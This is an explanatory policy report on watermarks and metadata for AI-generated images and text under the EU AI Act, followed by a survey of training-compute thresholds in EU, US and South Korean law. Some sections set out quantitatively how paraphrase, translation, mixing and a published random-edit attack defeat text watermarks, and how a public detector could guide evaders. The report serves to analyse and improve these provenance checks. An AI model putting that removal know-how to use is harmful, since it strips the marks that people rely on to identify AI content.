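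JPEG compression also damages watermarks more in small pictures. At the same JPEG setting, the decoders misread 20% of the bits on average in pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, but 7% in pictures of about 2,040 by 1,300. Most decoders shrink a large picture before reading it, which averages out much of the compression damage. A thumbnail on a search page may therefore lose a watermark that the full-size original would have kept.

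These results make the lack of test settings in Measure 3.3 of the EU Code look more serious. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* warns that even "JPEG quality 50" causes different amounts of damage depending on the software and the picture. The choice of edits can also reverse a ranking. StegaStamp had the worst detection rate of all eight systems after Google's spatial changes, yet Abud and colleagues rank it as the most robust overall of the 26 watermarks added to finished pictures. Their average includes many deliberate attacks, while Google's list covers everyday edits. A provider that picks its own benchmark could honestly report either result.

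Both studies tested only still images, so their detection rates don't apply to audio or video. Gowal and colleagues describe research on audio and video watermarks as sparse, possibly because many methods work across images, audio and video. This overlap is a reason to expect similar weaknesses, but a regulator would still need separate tests of operations such as time stretching and frame-rate changes.

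### Do generators add marks, and do platforms keep them?

A robust watermark helps only if the generator adds one. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators, producing at least two pictures with each and checking the files, the documentation and any available code. They found that 19 (38%) added machine-readable marks, and five of those marked only some of their pictures. Twelve systems used metadata and eight used an invisible watermark. Only Google's Gemini used both, and its metadata did not follow the C2PA standard at the time.

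The survey may have missed private watermarks because the researchers could test only for watermarks with a public detector. It also predates the AI Act's marking duty by more than a year, so it provides a baseline rather than a measure of compliance. Marks were much more common in systems from companies that ran their own models (eight out of ten) than in small apps built on other companies' models.

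Seven of the eight watermarked systems used the same open-source library, which Stability AI and Black Forest Labs include with some of their models. Gowal and colleagues note that Stability AI's watermarking relies on older mathematical techniques with known flaws. Abud and colleagues found that most of the changes they tested, other than mild compression, made watermarks of this older type almost unreadable, although many of those changes were deliberate attacks.

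Uploading a video to social media can also remove its metadata. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it contained C2PA metadata, and posted it on eight platforms using the default settings. All eight removed the metadata, though the test covered only one clip. Only YouTube told viewers that the clip was "altered or synthetic", and it put the notice in a description that they had to click to open. OpenAI said it also puts an invisible watermark in Sora videos, but its detector was for internal use only, so outsiders couldn't check whether the watermark had survived.

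A platform can also read the metadata, add its own label and then delete the original. Its users see the label, but anyone who downloads the file gets an unmarked copy. In 2025, the online publication Indicator tested how often platforms show such labels by publishing 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or about a third. Pinterest did best on images, labelling 55%.

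Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105. Every platform except Instagram had improved. Because Indicator posted only AI content, neither audit measured how often platforms wrongly label genuine photographs.

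Some of these failures occurred because the platform's software didn't check for a mark that had arrived intact. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that Meta's generator recorded the use of AI in a standard metadata field. Instagram read that field, at least for some pictures, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's C2PA metadata but not Google's.

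Watermarks also need detectors that can read them. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors at thirteen large providers, as described in Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Seven providers had no dedicated detector. Among the other six, only one detector recognised all the test images from its own company's generator.

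### What a second layer adds

A watermark tends to outlast metadata, but it holds far less data. SynthID-O holds 136 bits, or 17 letters of plain text, which is enough for a reference number but not for a record of who changed what. Young and colleagues therefore recommend putting an identifier in the watermark that a checker can use to look up a copy of the signed manifest on a server. If a platform deletes the metadata, the checker can still recover it, provided that the watermark survives and someone keeps the server running.

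Even without this link, two marks give a checker two chances to identify a picture. Suppose, for illustration, that a company puts both marks in 1,000 pictures. After a week online, the metadata survives in 40% of them and the watermark in 80%, with the watermark detector set to a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the two losses are independent, the chance that a picture loses both marks is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%. A checker can still identify 880 pictures, 80 more than with the watermark alone.

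In practice, one operation often damages both marks. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 pictures circulate as heavily compressed screenshots. All 200 lose their metadata, and only 40 keep a readable watermark. Among the other 800 pictures, the metadata survives in 50% and the watermark in 95%, independently of each other. Overall, metadata still survives in 400 pictures and the watermark in 800, as before. But 160 screenshots and 20 other pictures have lost both marks, so a checker can identify only 820. The metadata identifies just 20 pictures that the watermark misses, instead of 80.

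A company that tests each mark separately and multiplies the failure rates would miss this. It needs to put the same file through realistic sequences of operations. For example, *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) imitated a screenshot shared on social media by shrinking 500 watermarked images to 75% of their size, compressing them at JPEG quality 70 and enlarging them again.

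The same researchers study how the two marks can conflict. Someone can edit an AI-generated picture in software that attaches a valid manifest describing only human editing, while the watermark still identifies the picture as AI-made. Each mark passes its own check, so a platform needs a rule for which one to trust.

A watermark detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% will also wrongly flag about 1,000 of every million unmarked photographs a platform scans. Checking for signed metadata as well adds almost no false alarms, because a valid signature is extremely unlikely to appear by accident. But it doesn't remove the watermark detector's false alarms, because a genuine photograph without signed metadata looks the same to the metadata check as an AI picture that has lost it.

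Susser and colleagues argue that watermarks are better suited to measuring how much AI content a platform holds than to judging individual files. Detection errors matter less for that purpose if their rates are known, because the estimate can be corrected for them. If a detector catches 80% of marked pictures and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, and 8.09% of all uploads test positive, then about 10% of uploads came from a generator that marks its output. However, Article 50(2) requires each output to be detectable, and a platform-wide estimate doesn't show whether a particular picture is AI-generated.

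## Do marks in text survive editing, paraphrase and translation?

A text watermark usually survives copying and a few changed words if the text is long enough. Paraphrase often weakens it too much for a detector to find, and translation removes it unless the translating system adds its own mark. Text is harder to mark than pictures because the eye ignores fine variation in a picture, but a reader would notice almost any change to a finished sentence (Goedecke, 2026, *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*). Text watermarks are therefore added as the model writes, by influencing which of several suitable words it picks next.

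### How a token-level watermark works

Kirchenbauer and colleagues described the best-known scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). For each new token, the software takes four steps:

1. It uses a secret key and the preceding token or tokens to seed a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the model's vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The same key and the same preceding tokens always produce the same split.
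3. The software raises the model's score for every green token by a fixed amount, which makes those tokens more likely.
4. The model picks the next token. It can still pick a red one, so it can write the only correct word when that word happens to be red.

The detector needs the key and the model's method of dividing text into tokens, but not the model itself. It recreates the split at each position, counts the green tokens and computes

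z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

Here G is the number of green tokens, T is the length of the text in tokens, and g is the share of green tokens expected by chance. The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the chance count. With a threshold of 4, about three unmarked texts in 100,000 should test positive.

*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, compares two short passages about a turtle, with half the vocabulary designated "green". The watermarked passage has 72 green tokens out of 100, which gives a z-score of 4.4. The other has 51 out of 91, for a z-score of 1.15.

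The formula treats the colours of tokens as independent, but a repeated phrase repeats its colours. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns that z-scores produce more false positives in practice than the theory predicts. A company therefore has to check its threshold against real human writing.

The strength of the watermark signal depends on how much choice the model has at each step, which researchers measure as entropy. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), a sentence about Newton's most famous work has reached "Principia…". Only "Mathematica" can follow, so the watermark cannot influence the choice. Computer code has many such places. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that detection in generated code was close to chance when the public version of Google's watermark was run on two open-weight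 models.

### The watermarks in use in 2026

Google's SynthID-Text uses a tournament instead of a single green list. The model draws several candidate tokens from its probabilities, and each gets a pseudorandom score computed from the key and the preceding tokens. In a version with three rounds, eight candidates compete in pairs, the higher score wins each pairing, and the final winner becomes the next token. The detector recalculates the scores of the tokens in a text and checks whether their average is higher than expected by chance. One setting leaves the probabilities of any single answer unchanged, and another distorts them somewhat to strengthen the signal.

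Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024. Anthropic adds a version of it to text from every Claude model released after 2 August 2026, worldwide, and users cannot turn it off. OpenAI announced its own watermark, textGrain, on 5 October. The company planned to mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU by default within weeks, and to let business customers elsewhere switch the watermark on, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026).

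The lead developer of textGrain explained the idea to Fan Xiaoli (2026) in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a Chinese science newspaper article. Suppose a model describing the weather is equally likely to write "warm" or "cold". Half of all possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the two words remain equally likely, but someone with the right key can look for the change in probability. In some earlier schemes, the key and the context determined the next word, which made repeated answers to the same question too similar. TextGrain leaves part of the choice to chance, and *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) finds that this makes the watermark harder to detect.

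OpenAI set its detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. It found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages, but in substantially fewer on mathematics. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December, reports 91–95% detection at 256 tokens with 0.1% of unmarked texts wrongly flagged, and better results than SynthID-Text or textGrain. Both companies were testing their own methods, on unedited text.

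### What an edit does to the score

Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green, so g is 0.25, and a watermarked text of 200 tokens contains 100 green ones. The number expected by chance is 50, with a standard deviation of 6.1, so z is about 8.2, far above the threshold of 4.

Suppose someone paraphrases the text and the signal survives on 60 of the 200 tokens, or 30%. Half of those 60 are still green, which makes 30. A quarter of the other 140 are green by chance, which adds 35. With 65 green tokens, z falls to about 2.4 and the text tests negative.

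| Text | Tokens | Green tokens expected by chance | Green tokens found | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 200 | 50 | 100 | 8.2 |
| Paraphrased, signal on 30% of tokens | 200 | 50 | 65 | 2.4 |
| Paraphrased, signal on 30% of tokens | 1,000 | 250 | 325 | 5.5 |
| Fully translated | Any length | A quarter | About a quarter | About 0 |

The longer paraphrase tests positive because the surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to the text's length, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the length. If a fraction r of the signal remains, the detector needs 1/r² times as much text to reach the same score. The unedited text would reach a z of 4 at 48 tokens, while the paraphrase would need about 530. A full translation replaces every token, so r is zero and the detector cannot find the mark in a text of any length.

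The signal usually shrinks faster than the share of unchanged tokens. Each token's colour depends on the tokens before it, so replacing one token also weakens the signal in the next few. If the colour depends on the previous h tokens and an editor replaces a share d of all tokens at random, roughly (1 − d)^(h+1) of the signal remains. Puccetti reports that the green list's inventors recommend using the previous four tokens. With that setting, replacing 10% of the tokens leaves about 59% of the signal, and replacing 25% leaves about 24%. Designers can use fewer preceding tokens, or one fixed list for all positions, but this makes the lists easier for outsiders to work out.

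Real edits usually leave longer stretches of text intact than random edits would, as when a person rewrites two paragraphs and leaves the third alone. According to Puccetti, this is why a follow-up study by Kirchenbauer and colleagues found paraphrase less destructive to marks than one might fear.

A watermark can also go undetected when the marked text is unchanged but mixed into other writing. If someone pastes the 200 marked tokens into a report with 1,800 tokens of human writing, the report has about 550 green tokens, compared with 500 expected by chance, and z is only 2.6. Anthropic's documentation, as quoted by the United Nations University (UNU), lists text "mixed into other writing" among the cases in which its mark may not survive. A detector could test each passage separately, but each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

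### Experiments with editing and paraphrase

In OpenAI's tests, the detector found the watermark in 92% of unedited 400-token texts. After the researchers replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, it found 66%, and after they replaced 25%, it found 17%. Changing one word in four is fairly heavy editing, but someone adapting a draft to a house style might well do it.

These losses also make positive results less trustworthy. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays of this length, of which 1,000 come from the watermarked model. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector wrongly flags 90 of the other 9,000 essays. If nobody edits the marked essays, it finds 920 of them, so about 9% of its positive results are wrong. If students replace a quarter of the words in the marked essays, it finds only 170 but still wrongly flags 90 others, so about 35% of its positive results are wrong.

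Other researchers have reported much sturdier marks. Puccetti describes a 2023 method by Kuditipudi and colleagues that reliably detected marked text from as few as 35 tokens, even with up to half of them randomly replaced. The method's random numbers do not depend on neighbouring words, so changing a word damages the mark only at that word. But the method also depends heavily on entropy, or how freely the model can choose its words, so a result on text with many possible wordings may not carry over to the factual answers people often request from chatbots.

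*SemTrace* (2026) similarly summarises the wider research as showing that some of the signal can survive moderate rewriting by people or machines if the text is long enough, but that repeated paraphrasing can substantially weaken it. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't completely remove Claude's watermark, but rewriting every word will. Nemecek and colleagues consider this consistent with published research on SynthID-Text, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how much editing Claude's watermark can survive.

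### Experiments with translation

*Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* (2024) was the first systematic test of translation and covered two language models and three watermarks. It measured the chance that a detector scores a marked text higher than an unmarked one, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing. Translating a model's answers into another language lowered this chance to about 0.5 without reducing the quality of the answers.

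Translating a text into another language and back does less damage, because some of the original words return. *ChainMark* (2026) tested this on 300 watermarked texts of 200 tokens from three models. A program translated each text into French and back, then did the same with German, Russian and Chinese, for a total of 1,200 round trips. Because this watermark depends on pairs of neighbouring tokens, theory predicts that at least (1 − d)² of the z-score will remain, and the measured scores were at or above that level. In a separate test of a variant, about a quarter of the score remained after translation into Chinese and back. For a 200-token text with the test's typical signal, z would drop from about 14 to about 3.5, just below a threshold of 4.

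A provider that tests only the "translation cycles" named in the Code of Practice could therefore pass with longer texts even if its watermark does not survive one-way translation.

*Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* proposes a defence called X-SIR, which gives words with the same meaning in different languages the same colour, so that a green English word should become a green Dutch word. Mohamed and Gubri later found that this often fails, especially in Tamil. The usual explanation, according to *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026), is that models split words in less widely used languages into more, smaller pieces. A fragment of a Tamil word often has no English counterpart to share a colour with.

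Watermarks can also be weaker in text that a model writes directly in another language. *TextSeal* (2026) tested 6,000 questions and answers in five languages and found the strongest detection in Arabic and Chinese and the weakest in Japanese, at 51%. The paper attributes the Japanese result to the low entropy of East Asian scripts, but that is hard to reconcile with the strong result for Chinese. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) added watermarks to Wikipedia paragraphs by having a model reword them. With a strong watermark, the reworded text kept less of the original meaning in Spanish, French and Russian than in English, although the software that measured meaning may work better in English. The lead developer of textGrain told Fan that settings tuned for English need retuning for Chinese.

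A translating model can add a new watermark to the translation. Anthropic marks translations by Claude because Claude chooses every word. This goes further than the EU requires, since the Commission's guidelines exempt AI translation. If the fan in the earlier example had used a new Claude model, the Tamil scene would have been marked again, but the mark would identify Claude, not Gemini. A Tamil novelist who uses Claude to translate her own book also gets a marked text, and the detector cannot distinguish her translation from the fan's.

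### Watermarks tied to meaning

Paraphrase and translation change the words but mostly keep the meaning, so several researchers have tried to put the signal in the meaning. Their methods use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *SemTrace* describes an early example, SemStamp, which uses a secret key to divide the space of possible meanings into accepted and rejected regions. If the model writes a sentence whose meaning falls into a rejected region, it discards the sentence and writes another. A faithful paraphrase should stay in the same region, so the detector can still recognise it.

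A sentence-level watermark provides only one piece of evidence per sentence, while a token-level watermark provides one for nearly every word. A 200-token text has perhaps ten sentences. If the key accepts half of all meanings, all ten would be accepted by chance in one of every 1,024 texts, which is far weaker evidence than a z-score of 4. If the key accepts only a quarter of meanings, the chance falls to about one in a million, but the model then has to write four versions of each sentence on average. Each sentence that paraphrasing changes from an accepted meaning to a rejected one weakens the evidence further.

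Newer designs are meant to reduce these drawbacks. *SemField* (Gumma, Majumdar and Poria, 2026) gives each candidate sentence a continuous score instead of accepting or rejecting it, and chooses the one that adds most to the whole document's signal. Reordering the sentences does not change its detector's result. This is a limited advantage over token-level marks, which reordering disrupts only in the first few tokens of each moved sentence. *PASA* (Ai and He, 2026) groups meanings into clusters and reports better detection than vocabulary-based watermarks under both light and strong paraphrase, without changing the model's overall probabilities.

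The most relevant result on translation is in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder, 2026). Its method computes the watermark from the meaning of both the candidate word and its context, so the signal fades gradually as the wording changes. The paper reports some of the best robustness so far, particularly against translation, with less computation than other meaning-based methods. However, text quality is competitive only at lower watermark strength, so a provider still has to accept less readable text to get a more durable watermark.

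A mark that survives editing also makes it easier to blame a company for text its model never wrote. Someone can insert "not" into a watermarked medical answer, and the altered answer will still carry the mark of the model's maker. Puccetti therefore finds that no existing method meets all the requirements of Article 50(2) at once, because marks that survive heavy editing allow this kind of forgery and the ones that prevent it are easy to remove. A digital signature would reveal the change, but plain text has no place to store one.

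The watermarks that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have put into their products all work on tokens.

### The impossibility theorem

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. A watermark is strong if nobody with realistic computing power can erase it without making the output significantly worse. The first assumption is that someone trying to erase the mark can judge whether a text is still a good answer to the original request. The second is that they can make random changes that preserve quality often enough, and that a reasonable number of such changes can lead from one good answer to almost any other.

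The proof holds however the watermark works, and whether or not the attacker has the key. A detector with few false positives must treat most good answers as unmarked, because people could have written any of them. An attacker who keeps making random changes that preserve the answer's quality will therefore almost certainly reach an unmarked one eventually. Zhang and colleagues tested this attack on three existing text watermarks and removed all of them with only minor loss of quality.

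The first assumption seems safe, and the researchers expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve. The second fails when a question has only one good answer, but such an answer also leaves no room for a watermark. The theorem is convincing for long texts, and a law that required an unremovable text watermark would be impossible to comply with.

A text watermark can survive most routine edits without being strong in the theorem's sense. The theorem concerns a long, deliberate process, whereas an editor who shortens a press release makes only one set of changes.

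Translation also differs from the process in the theorem because a translator has to keep the original meaning, while the theorem's random changes only have to preserve quality and may end at a good answer with a different meaning. A meaning-based watermark could therefore in principle survive every faithful translation and still be removable by the method in the proof. The failure of current watermarks under translation is an engineering problem that researchers may yet solve.

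### Short texts and restricted detectors

OpenAI's figures suggest that the Code's 200-token line for free-form text is reasonable if nobody edits the text, but leaves little margin if someone does. The company's detector finds about four in five unedited passages of that length. In the worked example, paraphrased text needed about 530 tokens to reach the threshold on average, so about half of paraphrased texts of that length would still fall short.

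The 200-token threshold also corresponds to different text lengths in different languages, because models split words into more tokens in some languages than in others. Providers must therefore mark some Tamil texts that would be too short to need marking in English, although marks may be harder to detect in Tamil.

OpenAI restricts its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, as the Code allows, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Stellman (2026) reports in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still had no way to test a text for Claude's watermark in late November 2026. These restrictions protect people from careless accusations. Brookings, a US think tank, considers even a 1% false-positive rate too high for many practical uses, including education.

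Puccetti proposes a single public service that queries every company's detector, but this would compound the detectors' false positives. If 20 providers each wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, independently of one another, about 18% of human-written texts will be flagged by at least one. Lowering each provider's rate to 0.1% reduces the figure to about 2%, but each detector then misses more of the marked texts that people have edited.

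Another reason to keep detectors secret is that evaders could use a public one to check whether they had changed a text enough to avoid detection. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) tests a possible solution that uses two separate signals and lets the public detector read only one. Attackers who used the public detector to learn the watermark got better at imitating the public signal but did no better against the whole system. If such designs work in real products, the risk of evasion becomes a weaker reason to keep detectors secret, but false accusations remain a problem.

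Closed detectors also prevent outsiders from measuring routine watermark loss. A newspaper cannot find out whether its editing software removes watermarks, and a researcher cannot compare Claude's watermark losses in Tamil and Dutch. Nemecek and colleagues see this inability to check as the main failure of the current system, rather than watermarking itself. Their proposals include accredited audits and a shared test protocol. An audit would be especially useful for translation, where the Code sets no pass mark and the companies' published figures are least informative.

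### The case for and against requiring text marks

The case for a legal duty depends on how much AI text people pass on nearly unchanged. A watermark stays in copied text, so it is useful against bulk posting of machine-written reviews or articles that nobody takes the time to edit. It is also better evidence than a result from software that looks for typical AI phrasing. Goedecke doubts that text watermarks can last, but grants that a person is much more likely to write like Claude by accident than to reproduce its watermark.

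Watermarking seems to reduce quality only slightly. Nemecek and colleagues found that SynthID-Text changed prose no more than a different random seed did. It lowered the correctness of generated code by three percentage points on one model and by no measurable amount on the other. The duty to mark text has also sped up development. OpenAI introduced textGrain because of the AI Act, two months after Article 50 took effect.

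Critics reply that the duty affects the wrong people. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that Claude marks human writing it has only proofread, while an article written entirely by AI can appear without a visible label. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises a similar concern about press releases that people draft and Claude tidies up or translates. The objection is much stronger for translation, where the whole text has the mark, than for proofreading, where Claude may correct only a handful of words and the dilution arithmetic suggests that a detector will rarely pick them up.

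Language raises the most serious fairness problem. OpenAI argued in 2024, in a passage that Nemecek and colleagues cite, that detection especially burdens non-native speakers because they rely more on AI writing tools. A scientist who writes a paper in Portuguese and has Claude translate it will submit a marked English text, while a native speaker who has Claude draft a paper and then rewrites it thoroughly may submit an unmarked one. A journal or university that treats the mark as proof of AI authorship would get both cases wrong. Anthropic warns that the watermark shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point. The duty to mark text is easier to defend if institutions treat a positive result as a reason to ask how someone wrote the text and draw no conclusion from a negative one.

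## What does a training compute threshold count, and what does it miss?

Training compute has a weakness as a legal trigger because better data, new training methods or more computation at the time of use can change what a model can do, even though the compute count remains correct. As a result, some capable models fall below the legal thresholds, and some outdated ones stay above them.

### The thresholds in December 2026

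| Law | Threshold | Status | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, and the model can generate language, or images or video from text | Duties apply since 2 August 2025 | Documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of training content |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Duties apply since 2 August 2025 | Notifying the Commission, evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity |
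| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force | Transparency and incident reports; for large companies, also a published framework for managing catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California's |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP and two other conditions | In force since 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year | Assessing and reducing risks throughout the model's life, and a system for handling safety incidents |

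The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the lower EU threshold, which is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP exceeds it but does not count as general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech. An exceptionally versatile model counts even if its training compute is below the threshold.

The Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, above which the law presumes that a model's abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Arguing that safeguards make the model safe does not help, because the Commission treats safeguards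 as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a company above the threshold to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. The company normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours. The version New York originally passed also took into account how much a company had spent on training and included a clause on distilled models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the governor found that version not specific enough and agreed with the legislature to align it with California's law.

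South Korea's compute threshold is one of three conditions a system must meet before the safety obligations apply. BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), a software industry group's comments on a draft ministerial notice, lists the other two. The system must use the most advanced technology, and it must risk a broad and serious impact on life, physical safety and basic rights. The threshold is very probably in force, although the sources conflict. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* records that the signed version of the decree that sets the threshold left out the drafted safety provisions. But BSA and the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* both treat 10^26 FLOP as the current threshold.

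South Korea's rule may not yet apply to anyone. In January 2026, the government believed that no existing model, in the country or abroad, met the criteria, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). Outside estimates already put xAI's Grok 4 at several times 10^26 FLOP, so the government's view is presumably explained by the other two conditions or the lack of official compute figures.

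The 10^26-operation threshold comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above that size and share their safety test results. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### Have later laws changed the thresholds?

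Federal law has not displaced the American thresholds so far. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so any change has to come from the courts, Congress or the states.

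Members of Congress have drafted bills that would go further. A bipartisan House draft from June would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would also override state AI laws, and would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither has become law. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections but thinks a federal standard could follow.

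A federal definition could also influence California's definition of a frontier model. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update California's definition. The recommendations must follow any federal definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal left the 10^25 threshold unchanged. The Commission can adjust that threshold through a delegated act, which is quicker than amending the law.

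### How to estimate training compute

For many language models, a company can estimate training compute before it starts:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations for each parameter and token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter then takes about four more.

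Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Its compute is 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 10% below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Another 1.7 trillion tokens would bring it to that threshold, and it would need about 167 trillion in total to reach the American one.

The Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the training time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. One of its examples assumes chips that have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and achieve 50% of it. With 10,000 of these chips, the model above would take about 21 days to train. An auditor can use the same calculation to check a company's compute figure.

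Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so N in the formula should include only the active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, would need about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. That is less than a third of the count for the 100-billion-parameter model, although the mixture-of-experts model has ten times as many parameters.

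The Commission accepts compute estimates with an error of up to 30% of the reported figure, so a company that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith may have used 11.7 × 10^24. The company must keep monitoring its compute and notify the Commission if it learns that the model has crossed the threshold.

### Why quantization leaves the count unchanged

Storing 100 billion weights takes about 200 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but 50 gigabytes at 4 bits. Companies usually quantize a model, or store its weights in fewer bits, after training, so the smaller version still has a count of 9 × 10^24 training operations. Further training to repair lost accuracy adds to that count, but usually only slightly.

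Companies can also train at lower precision. Many modern chips perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, and the American laws count integer and floating-point operations alike. A company that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit training could therefore do about twice as many operations on the same chips in the same time, and cross a threshold without spending more.

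### What raises ability without raising the count

The Commission's examples show that training compute can be a poor measure of ability. To justify the 10^23 threshold, it lists eight small models without naming them. One has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has 600 million parameters, but its 36 trillion tokens bring it to 1.3 × 10^23. The descriptions match Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Microsoft reported about 69% for its model and Alibaba reported 53%, so the model below the threshold did better. Microsoft had trained it on heavily filtered web pages and text written by other models.

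Training methods also improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU's systemic-risk threshold, would take 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP two years later, a quarter of the threshold.

If that were the only change, legislators could keep up by lowering the thresholds regularly, the research group Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind noted in a 2025 article. They argued that a change in how companies train models is the larger problem. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, accounted for 90–99% of training compute. Companies now rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and is rewarded for successful attempts.

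OpenAI's o1 was an early example. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built it by training GPT-4o further, using less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Accuracy rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. Part of this gain came from letting o1 reason for longer before answering. Epoch AI estimates that using the extra training compute for more pre-training instead would have made almost no difference.

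Compute counts may partly reflect the gains from reinforcement learning as companies use more compute for it. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that this compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. Once a company uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, the model's total doubles under laws that count both stages. But the model may already have become much more capable when reinforcement learning had used only a tenth as much compute as pre-training.

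A training compute threshold does not count the computation used to run a model after training. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it generates, so the 100-billion-parameter model needs about 2 × 10^14 FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it first reasons for 100,000 tokens, it needs about 100 times as much and may solve a problem that it would otherwise get wrong. Its training compute is the same either way. Quantization makes each token cheaper, so it can let a company offer longer reasoning for the same price.

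Tools have a similar effect. Epoch AI points to Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's Claude models much better at programming by giving them access to software tools and files. It also reports that OpenAI's o3 performs significantly better with tools than without.

### Which computation does each law count?

| Computation | EU (10^25 threshold) | California and New York | South Korea (draft notice) | US order of 2023 |
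|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private training data | Yes | Not specified | Not specified | No |
| Training a separate model to score answers | No | Not specified | Not specified | No |
| Answering users | No | No | No | No |

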